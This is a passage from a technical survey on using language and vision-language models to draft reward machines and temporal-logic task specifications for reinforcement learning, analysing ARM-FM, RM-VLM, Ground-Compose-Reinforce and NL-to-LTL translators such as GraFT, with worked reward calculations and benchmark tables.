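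The UnlockPickup entry probably refers to UnlockToUnlock. The Farama Foundation's *Unlock Pickup* documentation describes a task with one door and a box, but *ARM-FM* elsewhere attributes to UnlockPickup a transition for losing the yellow key, and that transition appears in the UnlockToUnlock machine above. Without it, the machine would stay in u₁ after the agent dropped the key, so the agent would still be given the wrong subtask, opening the door, and would receive no penalty for dropping the key. The machine could still reward every completed run correctly, because the simulator doesn't let an agent unlock a door without the key.

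A draft may describe the task perfectly but give too few rewards for an agent to learn from. Rewarding the KeyCorridor agent only at the end would be correct, as the environment's own reward is, but the agent would be unlikely to find that reward by trial and error. Someone judging which of two finished trajectories was better would see nothing wrong with such a machine, because the problem appears when an agent tries to learn from it.

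The correction to KeyCorridor also made the machine depend on a purple door. In this task the agent has to search several rooms for a key, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* documentation, the mission gives no clue to where the key is. The revised machine leaves its initial state only when the agent stands in a purple doorway without the key. This is useful guidance if the key is behind the purple door, but if the key is in another room, an agent could find it, open the locked red door and still receive no reward from the machine. The machine also stops when the agent opens the red door, although the task is to pick up an object. Here too, the environment's own reward covered the rest of the task.

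In Meta-World, the person changed the rewards but kept the events, which they judged appropriate. The paper doesn't report how many comments or how much time any of the corrections took, so it doesn't show how much work the language model saved.

### Bonuses that change the best policy

Adding rewards for progress can change which behaviour is optimal. The researchers offer a proposition to rule this out. It compares the drafted machine's rewards with an original task that gives a reward only at the goal, and it assumes that

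1. no cycle of machine states has a positive total reward, and
2. the final reward is greater than the total reward of any trajectory that doesn't finish.

According to the proposition, under these conditions every policy that is optimal for the machine's rewards is also optimal for the original task. The paper only sketches a proof, and the claim is false when the agent discounts later rewards.

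Take γ = 0.99, the value used for the DQN, PPO and Rainbow agents, and a goal reward of 1. Suppose that one route reaches the goal in 10 steps without a bonus, while another takes 12 steps and earns a bonus of 0.1 at step 5. The machine has no cycles and the goal reward is larger than the bonus, so both conditions hold. Multiplying a reward at step t by γᵗ gives

- 10-step route: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904
- 12-step route: 0.1 × 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹² ≈ 0.095 + 0.886 = 0.981

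In the original task, the shorter route is better, at 0.904 against 0.886. With the bonus, the agent prefers the longer one.

Chance can cause the same failure without discounting. If collecting the bonus carries a 5% risk of never reaching the goal, the risky route is worth 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 on average, while the safe route is worth 1. MiniGrid's standard reward adds another distortion because it falls with the number of steps, as 1 − 0.9 × steps/limit. With a limit of 270 steps, a bonus of 0.1 would outweigh the reward lost to any detour shorter than 30 steps.

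The distortion in the MiniGrid experiments was probably small. In DoorKey, every successful route requires picking up the key and opening the door, so all of them earn the same bonuses and differ only in when they earn them. An optional bonus is more dangerous because the agent can take a detour to get it.

ARM-FM states that all its machines satisfy the proposition's condition on cycles, but the Meta-World machine doesn't. It gives 0.2 when the robot's hand is near the object and another 0.4 for grasping it. Letting go subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its initial state, where being near the object earns 0.2 again. A robot that keeps opening and closing its gripper therefore gains 0.2 per round. Raising the penalty for letting go to 0.6 would close this loophole, as would returning the machine to the "near the object" state instead. The agents' high success rates on most tasks suggest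 that they didn't settle into this loop. Still, the machine has this loophole even though the critic's checklist covered exploitable rewards and a person had adjusted the machine's rewards by hand.

Several machines also fail the condition on the final reward, counting only the machine's own rewards. KeyCorridor's earlier rewards add up to 0.55, and its final reward is 0.5. The figures for UnlockToUnlock are 0.6 and 0.3. For Craftium they are 1.5 and 1.25, after moving each reward to the transition it was presumably meant for. This matters less than a profitable loop, because an agent keeps its earlier rewards if it goes on to finish the task.

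### Bonuses that cancel out

The proof sketch describes the machine's rewards as a form of potential-based shaping, a method with a real guarantee. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward machine is not a shaping method in itself. Someone has to define a potential Φ, a number for each state that expresses how much progress it represents, and then add

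γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues apply this to reward machines, using a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that such an addition never changes the set of optimal policies. Over a whole episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and after discounting the two cancel. If every terminal state has a potential of zero, only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same for all routes.

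If the machine state after the bonus in the two-route example has a potential of 0.1 and all other states have a potential of zero, the agent on the longer route receives 0.099 at step 5. It then loses 0.001 on each of the next six steps (γ × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.001) and 0.1 on the last step. After discounting, these amounts add up to exactly zero, so the longer route is worth 0.886 again and the agent prefers the shorter one.

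The UnlockToUnlock rewards closely resemble differences in potential. With potentials of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 for u₀ to u₄, the rewards for keys and doors are the next potential minus the current one. They lack the factor γ, the small penalty for staying in a state, and the deduction at the end. Without the factor γ, the penalty for dropping a key doesn't quite cancel the reward for picking it up, because it comes a step later and is discounted to 0.099. Picking up and dropping a key forever would therefore still be worth about 0.05.

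Software can also choose the potentials. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute them from the machine's own rewards by treating each transition as a single action and calculating the value of every machine state. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) uses γ raised to the number of transitions left before the goal, and proves that shaping preserves optimal policies if all goal states have the same potential. A language model could draft the states and transitions, and a program could compute the bonuses. That would have avoided the profitable loop in Meta-World, and a person could have scaled the potentials freely without changing the optimal policy.

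The guarantee covers only the optimal policy, so learning may still go badly. In the experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, shaping helped ordinary Q-learning in grid worlds, but it made every method worse when one agent had to learn many tasks in a simulation with continuously moving balls. All terminal states must also have the same potential, whether they represent success or failure. In one of their examples, an agent that fails the task by breaking a decoration receives an immediate reward of 0.9 or 1.0, because the method has to bring the potential back to zero. This could mislead an agent during training, though not an optimal one.

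Shaping also takes the task reward as given. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) applies shaping to guidance from models that interpret images. The reward functions these models produce are often noisy and poorly aligned with the intended one, but in that paper the original reward still determines which policy is best. If the drafted machine is the only source of reward and leaves out the robot's drying rule, shaping will preserve a policy that lets the robot recharge while wet.

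## RM-VLM: drafted propositions recognised in images

ARM-FM's labelling functions are programs that need to read the simulator's variables. RM-VLM, by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, replaces them with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. A language model drafts the propositions and the reward machines, and the vision-language model decides which propositions hold in each image. In the experiments, one open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, did both jobs.

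The system starts from recorded trajectories that contain images and actions but no rewards. In most of the experiments the agent learns from these recordings alone, without acting in the environment. There are three environments, with four tasks in each:

- GeoGrid is an 8-by-8 grid seen from above, with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours.
- OGBench-Scene has a simulated robot arm, a drawer, a window, a button that locks each of them, and a cube.
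- MiniWorld-Pickup is a 3D room seen in first person, with a ball and a box in each of three colours.

### One set of propositions for all tasks

The first prompt contains every task planned for an environment and a request for one set of propositions that can express them all. Each proposition should describe something the tasks refer to directly. No two propositions may be negations of each other, and none may count anything, because the reward machine tracks progress.

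Because the tasks share their propositions, the vision-language model has to label the recordings only once. That took about 70 GPU-hours for OGBench-Scene and 125 for MiniWorld-Pickup, so repeating it for each task would take a lot of compute.

Joint drafting also lets one task use a proposition that another task's description introduced. "Open both the drawer and the window" doesn't mention locks, although a locked drawer won't open. Another task is to close the drawer and window and then lock them again, so the shared set has to include the locks. The machine for the first task can then use them too. If the first task were drafted alone, the prompt's rules would probably lead the model to leave the locks out.

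The same rules could do harm when the user forgets to mention something. If no task description mentioned water, a model following the rules would leave it out, even if the description of the grid included it, and no reward machine could then enforce the drying rule.

### Small machines combined into a large one

Next, the language model drafts a machine for each task. If parts of a task can be done in any order and don't restrict each other, the model writes a separate machine for each part. Software then combines these into a product machine, which has one state for every combination of the smaller machines' states.

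Suppose the task is "open both the drawer and the window", and the drawer's machine has three states (locked, unlocked and open) and four transitions, two forward and two back. The window's machine has the same structure. Their product has nine states, and 24 transitions in which only one of the two machines changes state. A model that wrote the task as a single machine would have to get all of these right.

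The prompt sets the reward at 1 for reaching the accepting state, 0 for steps on the way, and −1 for leaving the accepting state again. A repeating task earns 1 per completed cycle. The model therefore drafts propositions and transitions but has almost no control over rewards, where several of ARM-FM's mistakes occurred.

The prompt also contains a list of physical constraints that a person wrote for each environment. Some are plain facts, such as that the drawer must be unlocked before it can open. Others are close to instructions for what the model should write. For example, the task "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box" doesn't specify whether picking up a ball in between makes the attempt fail. The list for MiniWorld-Pickup adds that when a task gives a strict order, the machine should reject every pickup that isn't the next one expected. Without that line the model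 would have had to guess, as it would with the drying rule.

### The drafting test

Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared the drafts with propositions and reward machines written by experts, using ten runs for each of the 12 tasks. In every run, the drafted propositions could express everything the task needed, though they sometimes divided things up differently from the experts' propositions. In GeoGrid, the experts used five propositions, three for colours and two for shapes, while Gemma wrote six, one per object. The two sets are interchangeable for these tasks, since "on a red object" means "on the red circle or on the red triangle". Gemma also translated between the two vocabularies for the comparison, so a mistranslation could have hidden or created a difference. It used all but one of the 173 propositions it drafted in the machines it wrote afterwards.

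The next test was whether each drafted machine was trace-equivalent to the expert's. This table gives the number of successes in ten runs:

| Task | Propositions given, separate machines | Propositions given, single machine | Propositions drafted, separate machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, each of four tasks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| OGBench: Open | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| OGBench: Close+Lock | 10 | 0 | 10 |
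| OGBench: Cube-in-Drawer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| OGBench: Cube+Window | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| MiniWorld: Sequence | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MiniWorld: Logic | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| MiniWorld: Safety | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| MiniWorld: Alternation | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Total out of 120 | 120 | 87 | 114 |

With the experts' propositions and a separate machine for each independent part of a task, the model succeeded every time. When it had to write a single machine, it failed in all 30 runs on the three OGBench tasks that can be completed in several orders. The paper doesn't specify whether the 33 failed single machines were malformed or described the wrong task.

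When the model also drafted the propositions, six of the 120 machines failed. All six were malformed, for example because they were non-deterministic. A machine is non-deterministic if the same set of propositions can trigger two transitions from one state to different states. If one transition requires a red object and the other a box, picking up the red box triggers both. Software can find such faults without knowing what the user wants, so detecting these six errors didn't require a person.

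When the model wrote separate machines, the test found no well-formed draft that described the wrong task. This is a strong result, but it covers only 12 short task descriptions, and the hand-written constraints had already settled some ambiguities. The expert's machine also counts as correct by definition, so if the expert and the model had both misread what a user wanted, the test would have recorded a success.

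The paper treats two machines as equivalent if they have the same "minimal" accepting sequences of up to 15 steps. This test doesn't directly compare the rewards along the way. The paper also doesn't specify whether "minimal" means that the machine accepts only at the last step or that no step can be dropped. Under the second definition, the test couldn't distinguish the drying machine from the lava-and-recharge machine, because both accept [recharge], and every longer sequence that either accepts can be reduced to [recharge] by dropping the other steps.

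### Labelling the images

The vision-language model labels the recordings by answering one question at a time, such as "Is the drawer open?", for a series of frames. It first sees a description of the scene, an example image where the answer is yes, and one where it is no. In MiniWorld-Pickup, where the propositions are events, the model instead looks for the frame in which each object disappears, and the software matches that frame to the nearest pickup action. A small neural network learns to reproduce the labels, because querying the large model at every step of a running task would cost too much.

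The labels were excellent in two environments. In GeoGrid they were 99.6% accurate. In MiniWorld-Pickup, 99% of the reported events were real, and the model found 97% of the events that occurred. Accuracy in OGBench-Scene depended on the proposition:

| Proposition | Accuracy | Share of true cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cube is in the drawer | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| Drawer is unlocked | 98.3% | 98.0% |
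| Window is unlocked | 97.0% | 96.2% |
| Drawer is open | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| Window is fully open | 59.0% | 40.3% |

The window was not fully open in 64% of the frames, so a program that always answered "no" would have been more accurate than the model. The locks were easier to recognise, probably because the handles turn red when locked. A proposition can therefore be right for a reward machine but hard to recognise in images.

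### A belief over machine states

A single wrong label can put a reward machine into the wrong state, where it may stay for the rest of the episode. One remedy is to ignore uncertain labels. Parać and colleagues tried this in an office task where a detected event was real with probability 0.8. Agents that accepted events with a probability above 0.7 learned the task, but those that required 0.9 rejected every detection and learned nothing.

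RM-VLM instead keeps a belief ũ, which assigns a probability to each machine state. Let L̃ be the set of propositions that the labels report at one step, and L the set that is actually true. For every pair of machine states u and u′, the system computes

C[u, u′, L̃] = Σ_L P(L | u) · 1[δᵤ(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L).

The sum runs over all possible true sets L, and each term has three factors:

- P(L | u) is the prior, the probability that L is true while the machine is in state u.
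- 1[δᵤ(u, L) = u′] is 1 if L takes the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise.
- P(L̃ | L) is the probability of getting the reported labels if L is true. It depends on each proposition's true-positive rate (how often the labels report it when it holds) and false-positive rate (how often they report it when it doesn't).

The new belief is then

ũₜ[u′] ∝ Σᵤ ũₜ₋₁[u] · C[u, u′, L̃ₜ₋₁],

where the sign ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1.

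Take the robot with the unreliable water detector again, and suppose its other labels are reliable. The true-positive rate is still 0.9, the false-positive rate 0.1 and the chance of water 5%, now counting only tiles that are not lava, dryers or chargers. The robot starts out dry, and the labels report water:

- dry to wet: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
- dry to dry: 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095

Dividing both by their sum, 0.14, gives a belief of 0.32 that the robot is wet and 0.68 that it is dry. If the labels are empty at the next step, the same calculation gives 0.33 and 0.67. The belief hardly changes because a robot that was already wet would still be wet on a blank tile.

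RM-VLM's basic reward is the change in the expected total reward that the machine has given so far. If the robot now recharges, there is a 0.67 probability that it was dry and earned 1, so it receives 0.67. A machine that took the labels as correct would give it nothing. When the belief is certain, RM-VLM's basic reward equals the machine's ordinary reward.

Parać and colleagues had already used a belief over machine states, but they treated the propositions as independent of one another and of the machine's state. RM-VLM's prior can rule out impossible combinations. In GeoGrid, every object has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" without a shape must contain an error. In an example from the paper, the task is to reach a red object, with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. After a report of "red" alone, the belief that the agent has reached one is only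 6%. After a report of both "red" and "circle", it is 84%.

The prior can also depend on the stage of the task. While the machine is in the state where the drawer is locked, the prior probability that the drawer is open is zero, so a false report of an open drawer can't complete the task. This works only if the machine has a separate state for the unlocked drawer, which is one reason the drafting prompt includes a request for preconditions that the task description leaves out.

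The language model can also draft the prior. For each machine state, it states whether a proposition is true and whether a single action could change it, and software converts the answers into probabilities. The probabilities matched the experts' prior in 119 of 120 runs, after the researchers set the one free parameter to reproduce the experts' values. In the remaining run, the model didn't follow the required format.

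The true- and false-positive rates can't be worked out from the task description, so Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimated them by comparing the model's labels with true labels on some of the trajectories. Someone using the system on a physical robot would have to label a few recordings by hand or get the true labels another way.

### What the success rates measure

The researchers trained the agents using propositions, machines and priors written by experts. The success rates therefore measure how well the system recognises propositions and turns them into rewards, not how well the language model drafts. The researchers did not run the whole process from a task description to a trained agent, and the vision-language model never had to recognise propositions that the language model had drafted.

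The three comparison methods had no reward machine. One imitated the recorded actions. In the other two, the vision-language model judged the entire task, either by estimating progress from shuffled frames or by finding the frame where the task was complete. The next table shows the best result among these methods, followed by the results for agents with a reward machine that treated labels as correct, used the belief, or received true labels. All used an offline learning algorithm called IQL, and each figure is an average over five training runs.

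| Task | Best without a machine | Labels treated as correct | Belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: Sequence | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Loop | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Logic | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GeoGrid: Safety | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OGBench: Open | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| OGBench: Close+Lock | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| OGBench: Cube-in-Drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
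| OGBench: Cube+Window | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MiniWorld: Sequence | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MiniWorld: Logic | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniWorld: Safety | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| MiniWorld: Alternation | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

(The figures for Loop are completed cycles relative to an agent with true labels.)

The agents with a belief beat the methods without a machine on all 12 tasks, usually by a wide margin. They also had an expert's account of the task's structure, which the other methods lacked, so the margin partly reflects that knowledge. Part of the advantage came from memory. When the model judged progress on "reach a triangle, then a circle" from shuffled frames, its estimates correlated at only 0.54 with the true order of the frames. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the researchers split each trajectory at the triangle, as a reward machine does,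 and had the model judge the two halves separately.

In GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, the labels were so accurate that the belief made almost no difference. The lower scores in MiniWorld-Pickup can't be due to labelling errors, because true labels didn't improve them much. In OGBench-Scene, the belief raised success on three of the four tasks. A simpler belief without the structured prior did no better there than treating the labels as correct, and scored only 0.13 on Close+Lock. However, the agents without the structured prior also had simpler machines, with no separate state for "unlocked", so the comparison tests the prior and the extra states together.

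Close+Lock was the only task where agents trained with the belief scored far below those trained with true labels, at 0.53 against 0.97. It is also the only task that requires recognising that the drawer and window are closed, and those labels were the least reliable. But poor labels don't fully explain the result. When FQL replaced IQL as the learning algorithm, agents reached 0.92 from the same rewards, though FQL did worse than IQL on the two cube tasks. And IQL reached 0.98 on "Open", which depends on the same two propositions as Close+Lock. Label accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much labelling errors will reduce performance.

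### How much error is too much

To study errors more systematically, the researchers took true GeoGrid labels and flipped each one with a small probability. The Logic task requires the agent to visit all six objects, red before blue and blue before green. When the labels were treated as correct, flipping 0.5% of them put the machine in a wrong state in 15% of episodes, flipping 2% did so in 46%, and flipping 5% did so in 75%. An episode in the training data lasts about 47 steps with five labels each, so even a 0.5% rate produces about one wrong label per episode.

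| Labels flipped | Success, labels treated as correct | Success with belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The belief helps more as the labels get worse, provided the system has a reasonable estimate of the error rate. Assuming half the true rate did no harm, and assuming twice the true rate did little harm when 2% of labels were wrong. But when 5% were wrong, the doubled estimate made the agent fail completely, because it spread the belief over too many machine states to be useful. These artificial errors were independent of each other, whereas a vision-language model may misjudge the same window in the same way for many frames in a row.

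RM-VLM adds potential-based shaping to its rewards, including the factor γ that ARM-FM's bonuses lacked. In an optional extension, the vision-language model also estimates how close the agent is to making each proposition true. The extension sometimes sped up early learning but had little effect on final success and occasionally misled the agent.

### Learning to recognise propositions from labelled examples

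In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, a person chooses the propositions, and a neural network learns to recognise them in images by training on trajectories with every step correctly labelled. The agent then practises in the environment, using the network's labels and a reward machine to compute its own rewards.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues describe these labels as manual, but in their experiments a program they wrote for each environment produced the labels, though human annotators could also supply them. GeoGrid, an environment introduced in this work, needed 5,000 labelled trajectories of random movement. For DrawerWorld, a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, the researchers steered the arm themselves and recorded 350 trajectories.

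The small DrawerWorld dataset was enough for the agent to learn tasks that the data never showed. None of the trajectories involved deliberately handling more than one box, but the agent learned to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in that order, with a success rate of 1.00. It had learned to recognise each lifted box separately, and the reward machine specified the order. The success rate was 0.61 on a harder task, finding the green box in a closed drawer and lifting it. The researchers also trained a network on the same data to predict the rewards for whole tasks directly. In DrawerWorld its predictions were badly wrong, and the agent learned behaviour that earned high predicted rewards but almost no real ones.

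RM-VLM avoids most of this labelling. In another GeoGrid experiment, where the agents practised in the environment, those with Gemma's labels eventually did as well as those whose network had learned from true labels. GeoGrid is an easy case, though, since Gemma's labels were nearly perfect. For the window in OGBench-Scene, a few hundred labelled trajectories might well be worth the effort. A system could also combine the two methods, using labelled examples only for the propositions that the vision-language model recognises poorly.

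*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* treats the network's labels as correct and keeps no belief over machine states. It uses shaping based on the agent's estimated progress towards each proposition, and without this shaping it learned none of the DrawerWorld tasks. The researchers left the factor γ out of the shaping formula because the agents learned much better without it, although this gives up some of the theoretical guarantees.

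### A wrong transition in a well-formed machine

The main method in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* starts from a finished reward machine. In a separate test, Li and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, draft machines for the four GeoGrid tasks. The models received the propositions and only had to write the transitions and rewards. Each model had five attempts per task, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

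The o3 model drafted a correct reward machine in all 20 attempts, and its machines had the same structure as the researchers' own. GPT-4o was correct in 15 attempts. It succeeded every time on three tasks but failed all five times on Logic, for which the researchers' machine has 10 states and 18 transitions. Each failed draft had a single wrong transition.

The task descriptions in this test were more detailed than RM-VLM's. The Logic description specified that circles and triangles of the same colour could come in either order, and that reaching any object out of order should end the episode with a reward of 0. GPT-4o made its mistakes even though the description left little to interpret. Gemma's 40 drafts of the GeoGrid machines were all correct despite shorter descriptions, but its prompts contained much more advice on how to build a machine, so the scores don't show which model was better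 at drafting.

GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to detect than the malformed machines in RM-VLM's test. Each GPT-4o draft differed from the correct machine in one transition, which changed the rewards. A check for non-determinism can't detect that a transition leads to the wrong state, and neither can a trajectory that never uses that transition. Li and colleagues could find the errors because they knew which machine they wanted.

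## Drafting temporal-logic formulas and compiling them into rewards

When a language model drafts a temporal-logic formula, it writes only conditions, such as "no lava until the robot recharges", and a standard algorithm works out the states and transitions. When GPT-4o drafted the Logic machine directly, it sent a transition to the wrong state, an error the algorithm won't make. But if the formula is wrong, the machine will be too.

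### From a sentence to a reward

Take the instruction "Get to a recharge tile without touching lava, and if you step in water, visit a dryer before you recharge." Turning it into rewards takes six steps:

1. A person or a model chooses the propositions: lava, water, dryer and recharge.
2. A model "lifts" the sentence, which means replacing each phrase that refers to a proposition with a placeholder: "Get to p1 without touching p2, and if you step in p3, visit p4 before you p1." Here "a recharge tile" and "recharge" need the same placeholder.
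3. A model translates the lifted sentence into a formula: (¬p2 ∧ (p3 → (¬p1 U p4))) U p1.
4. A model or a lookup table "grounds" the formula by linking each placeholder to a condition that the labelling function can detect.
5. Software compiles the formula into a DFA.
6. A designer attaches rewards to the DFA.

After grounding, the formula is

(¬lava ∧ (water → (¬recharge U dryer))) U recharge.

Before its first recharge, the robot must stay off lava, and whenever it is on water, it must reach a dryer before recharging. The formula places no constraints on what happens afterward, so it is simpler than the earlier one, which also covers robots that keep moving.

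One way to compile a formula is progression, which Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*. After each step, software rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. For the robot:

- Water adds the condition ¬recharge U dryer, and a dryer removes it again.
- Recharging turns the formula into "true" if that condition is absent and "false" if it is present.
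- Lava turns the formula into "false".

Only four formulas can arise: the original, the original with the extra condition, "true" and "false". They correspond to the dry, wet, success and failure states of the drying machine, and a reward of 1 for reaching "true" reproduces that machine's rewards. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do It for HER* that a DFA with such an all-or-nothing reward is a simple reward machine.

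Several systems from 2023 shaped how sentences are translated into formulas. NL2TL has GPT-3.5 lift the sentence and a smaller fine-tuned model, T5, translate it. Lang2LTL also lifts first, but replaces each phrase with a descriptive word. nl2spec shows users how it translated each fragment of the sentence into part of the formula, so they can correct one fragment at a time. On 36 difficult sentences, nl2spec with OpenAI's Codex model reached 86% accuracy with such corrections and at most 58% without them, according to figures reproduced in *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026).

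Translation methods typically assume that someone has already supplied the propositions, as *CEDAR* (2026) notes.

### Restricting the model to grammatical formulas

The main idea of English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, is to stop the translator from considering ungrammatical output. Their system, GraFT, uses T5, which writes a formula one token at a time. A token is a word, a symbol or a piece of one. T5 normally chooses among about 32,000 tokens by giving each token v a score z_v and converting the scores into probabilities. GraFT keeps track of the formula's grammar as T5 writes and sets the score of every illegal token to −∞. If V_t is the set of legal tokens at step t, each of them gets the probability

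p′(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_{u ∈ V_t} exp(z_u).

At most 20 tokens are legal at any step. After "¬recharge U", for example, the next token must begin the second operand of U ("until"), so a proposition or an opening parenthesis is legal, but "∧" and a closing parenthesis are not.

GraFT applies the same restriction during training, using the grammar to determine which tokens are legal at each step of the correct formula. If T5 gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6, the other legal tokens 0.2 in total, and illegal tokens 0.2, the restriction raises the correct token's probability to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The training loss, −ln p, falls from 0.51 to 0.29. Training then only teaches T5 to choose among legal tokens, because the illegal ones no longer affect the loss.

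The restriction doesn't change the relative odds of two legal tokens. If T5 assigns "∧" twice the probability of "U" after "¬recharge", "∧" is still twice as likely once the illegal tokens are removed.

GraFT also lifts sentences differently. It uses BERT, a small model, to label each word of the original sentence with the number of the proposition it refers to, or 0 if it refers to none. A model such as GPT-4 lifts a sentence by rewriting it, and may change other words too. In one example, the word "eventually" disappeared. On Navi, a dataset of navigation commands, BERT lifted 99.99% of sentences correctly after training on other Navi sentences, and GPT-4 lifted 87%. When the researchers joined sentences into longer ones with 11 to 15 propositions each, GPT-4's accuracy fell to between 70% and 72% on the three datasets they used, while BERT's stayed above 95%.

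The other two datasets, CW and GLTL, also pair robot commands with formulas. The next table shows the percentage of correct formulas on 1,000 sentences from each dataset. NL2LTL, a different system from NL2TL, matches sentences to predefined formula patterns.

| System | Training sentences | CW | GLTL | Navi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2LTL with GPT-4o-mini | none | 69.9 | 74.4 | 65.3 |
| nl2spec with GPT-4o-mini | none | 78.6 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
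| T5 without lifting | 2,000 | 68.1 | 55.9 | 56.3 |
| NL2TL with GPT-4 for lifting | 500 | 91.5 | 82.6 | 83.7 |
| GraFT | 500 | 97.7 | 91.5 | 85.0 |
| NL2TL with GPT-4 for lifting | 2,000 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 90.0 |
| GraFT | 2,000 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.1 |

GraFT's advantage over NL2TL comes from both better lifting and the grammar restriction. In a separate comparison of translation models, the researchers attribute gains of 0.9% to 42.1% to the restriction, most notably when training data was scarce.

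The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the datasets contain few distinct formulas: 39 in CW, 188 in GLTL and 142 in Navi. Each formula has 50 to 60 sentences on average, so a model can do well by matching each sentence to a formula it has already seen. When trained on two datasets and tested on the third, GraFT scored 63% on CW, 41% on GLTL and 21% on Navi, and NL2TL did worse on all three. Unfamiliar sentences can't be the only reason for these low scores, because the GraFT model trained on GLTL and Navi also scored only 48% on GLTL itself, which the paper doesn't explain.

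### Accuracy on other tests

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) also tested grounding. Its benchmark, VLTL-Bench, fills 43 sentence templates with actions from a warehouse, a traffic system and a search-and-rescue mission. NL2TL's translator scored 100% on sentences the researchers had already lifted correctly. Grounding was much harder because a model had to work out, for example, that "the glass for alcoholic beverage" meant the object `wine_glass`. In the warehouse scenario, the best model tested, GPT-4.1-mini, linked only 34% of propositions to the right condition. When systems had to lift, translate and ground, the best one produced a correct formula for 46% to 60% of sentences, depending on the scenario.

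Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 897 different formulas at random instead of using templates. They added rewritten versions of some formulas, turned them all into English with fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results, producing 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, translating 68% of the sentences correctly without examples and 69% with a few examples in the prompt. GPT-5.5 scored 63% and 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, but sentence length mattered much less.

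In a further test, the propositions were coloured regions on a robot's map, and Opus 4.7 got only 48% right. The researchers attribute the drop to the model also having to ground the propositions and interpret the actions.

These percentages are a poor guide to how a model would handle the drying rule. Some of the random formulas nest temporal operators nine deep, while the robot's formula nests two. The paraphrases were also unreliable. The researchers reviewed the ones that every model had translated wrongly and rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The review did not cover faulty paraphrases that at least one model happened to translate "correctly".

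Results on real requirements vary too. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from software documents five times, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The models also had to choose the propositions. GPT 5.2 was right in 83% of its attempts and GPT 5-mini in 63%. An older model, GPT-4o, got only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements right in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025).

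Small fine-tuned models can beat much stronger general ones on a benchmark's own sentences. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty example translations and tested it on sentences from the NL2TL benchmark. It got 50% to 65% of the LTL formulas wrong, depending on their difficulty. A T5 model fine-tuned for the benchmark got about 2% wrong. T5 is far smaller and older than GPT-5.2, so it is unlikely to interpret English better. It has probably learned the benchmark builders' conventions for formalising sentences, which may not match what another user means by the same sentences.

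### Three meanings of "correct"

A formula can be correct in three senses: it may follow the grammar, match a reference formula, or match what the user wanted.

Software can easily check that a formula is grammatical. (A grammatical formula is often called valid, but in logic a valid formula is true on every trace, so it would be useless as a task.) Software can also check that at least one trace satisfies the formula and at least one doesn't. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a translator using these checks as rewards. In tests across 13 technical domains, 86% of its formulas passed all the checks, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference.

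Restricting which tokens a model can output guarantees at most that its formulas are grammatical. When Quansah and Bonnah removed the restriction from their system, the share of well-formed formulas fell from 94% to 87%, but the share matching the reference fell only from 28% to 25%. Andresel and colleagues combined a restriction with a prompt that spelled out the grammar and tested four small models. All four wrote more well-formed formulas than with a plain prompt, but fewer correct ones. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the share of well-formed formulas rose from 51% to 86%, while the share of correct ones fell from 31% to 27%. The longer prompt probably caused the drop, since adding the restriction without changing the prompt improved both figures. Adding similar sentences and their translations to the prompt raised the share of correct formulas to 67%.

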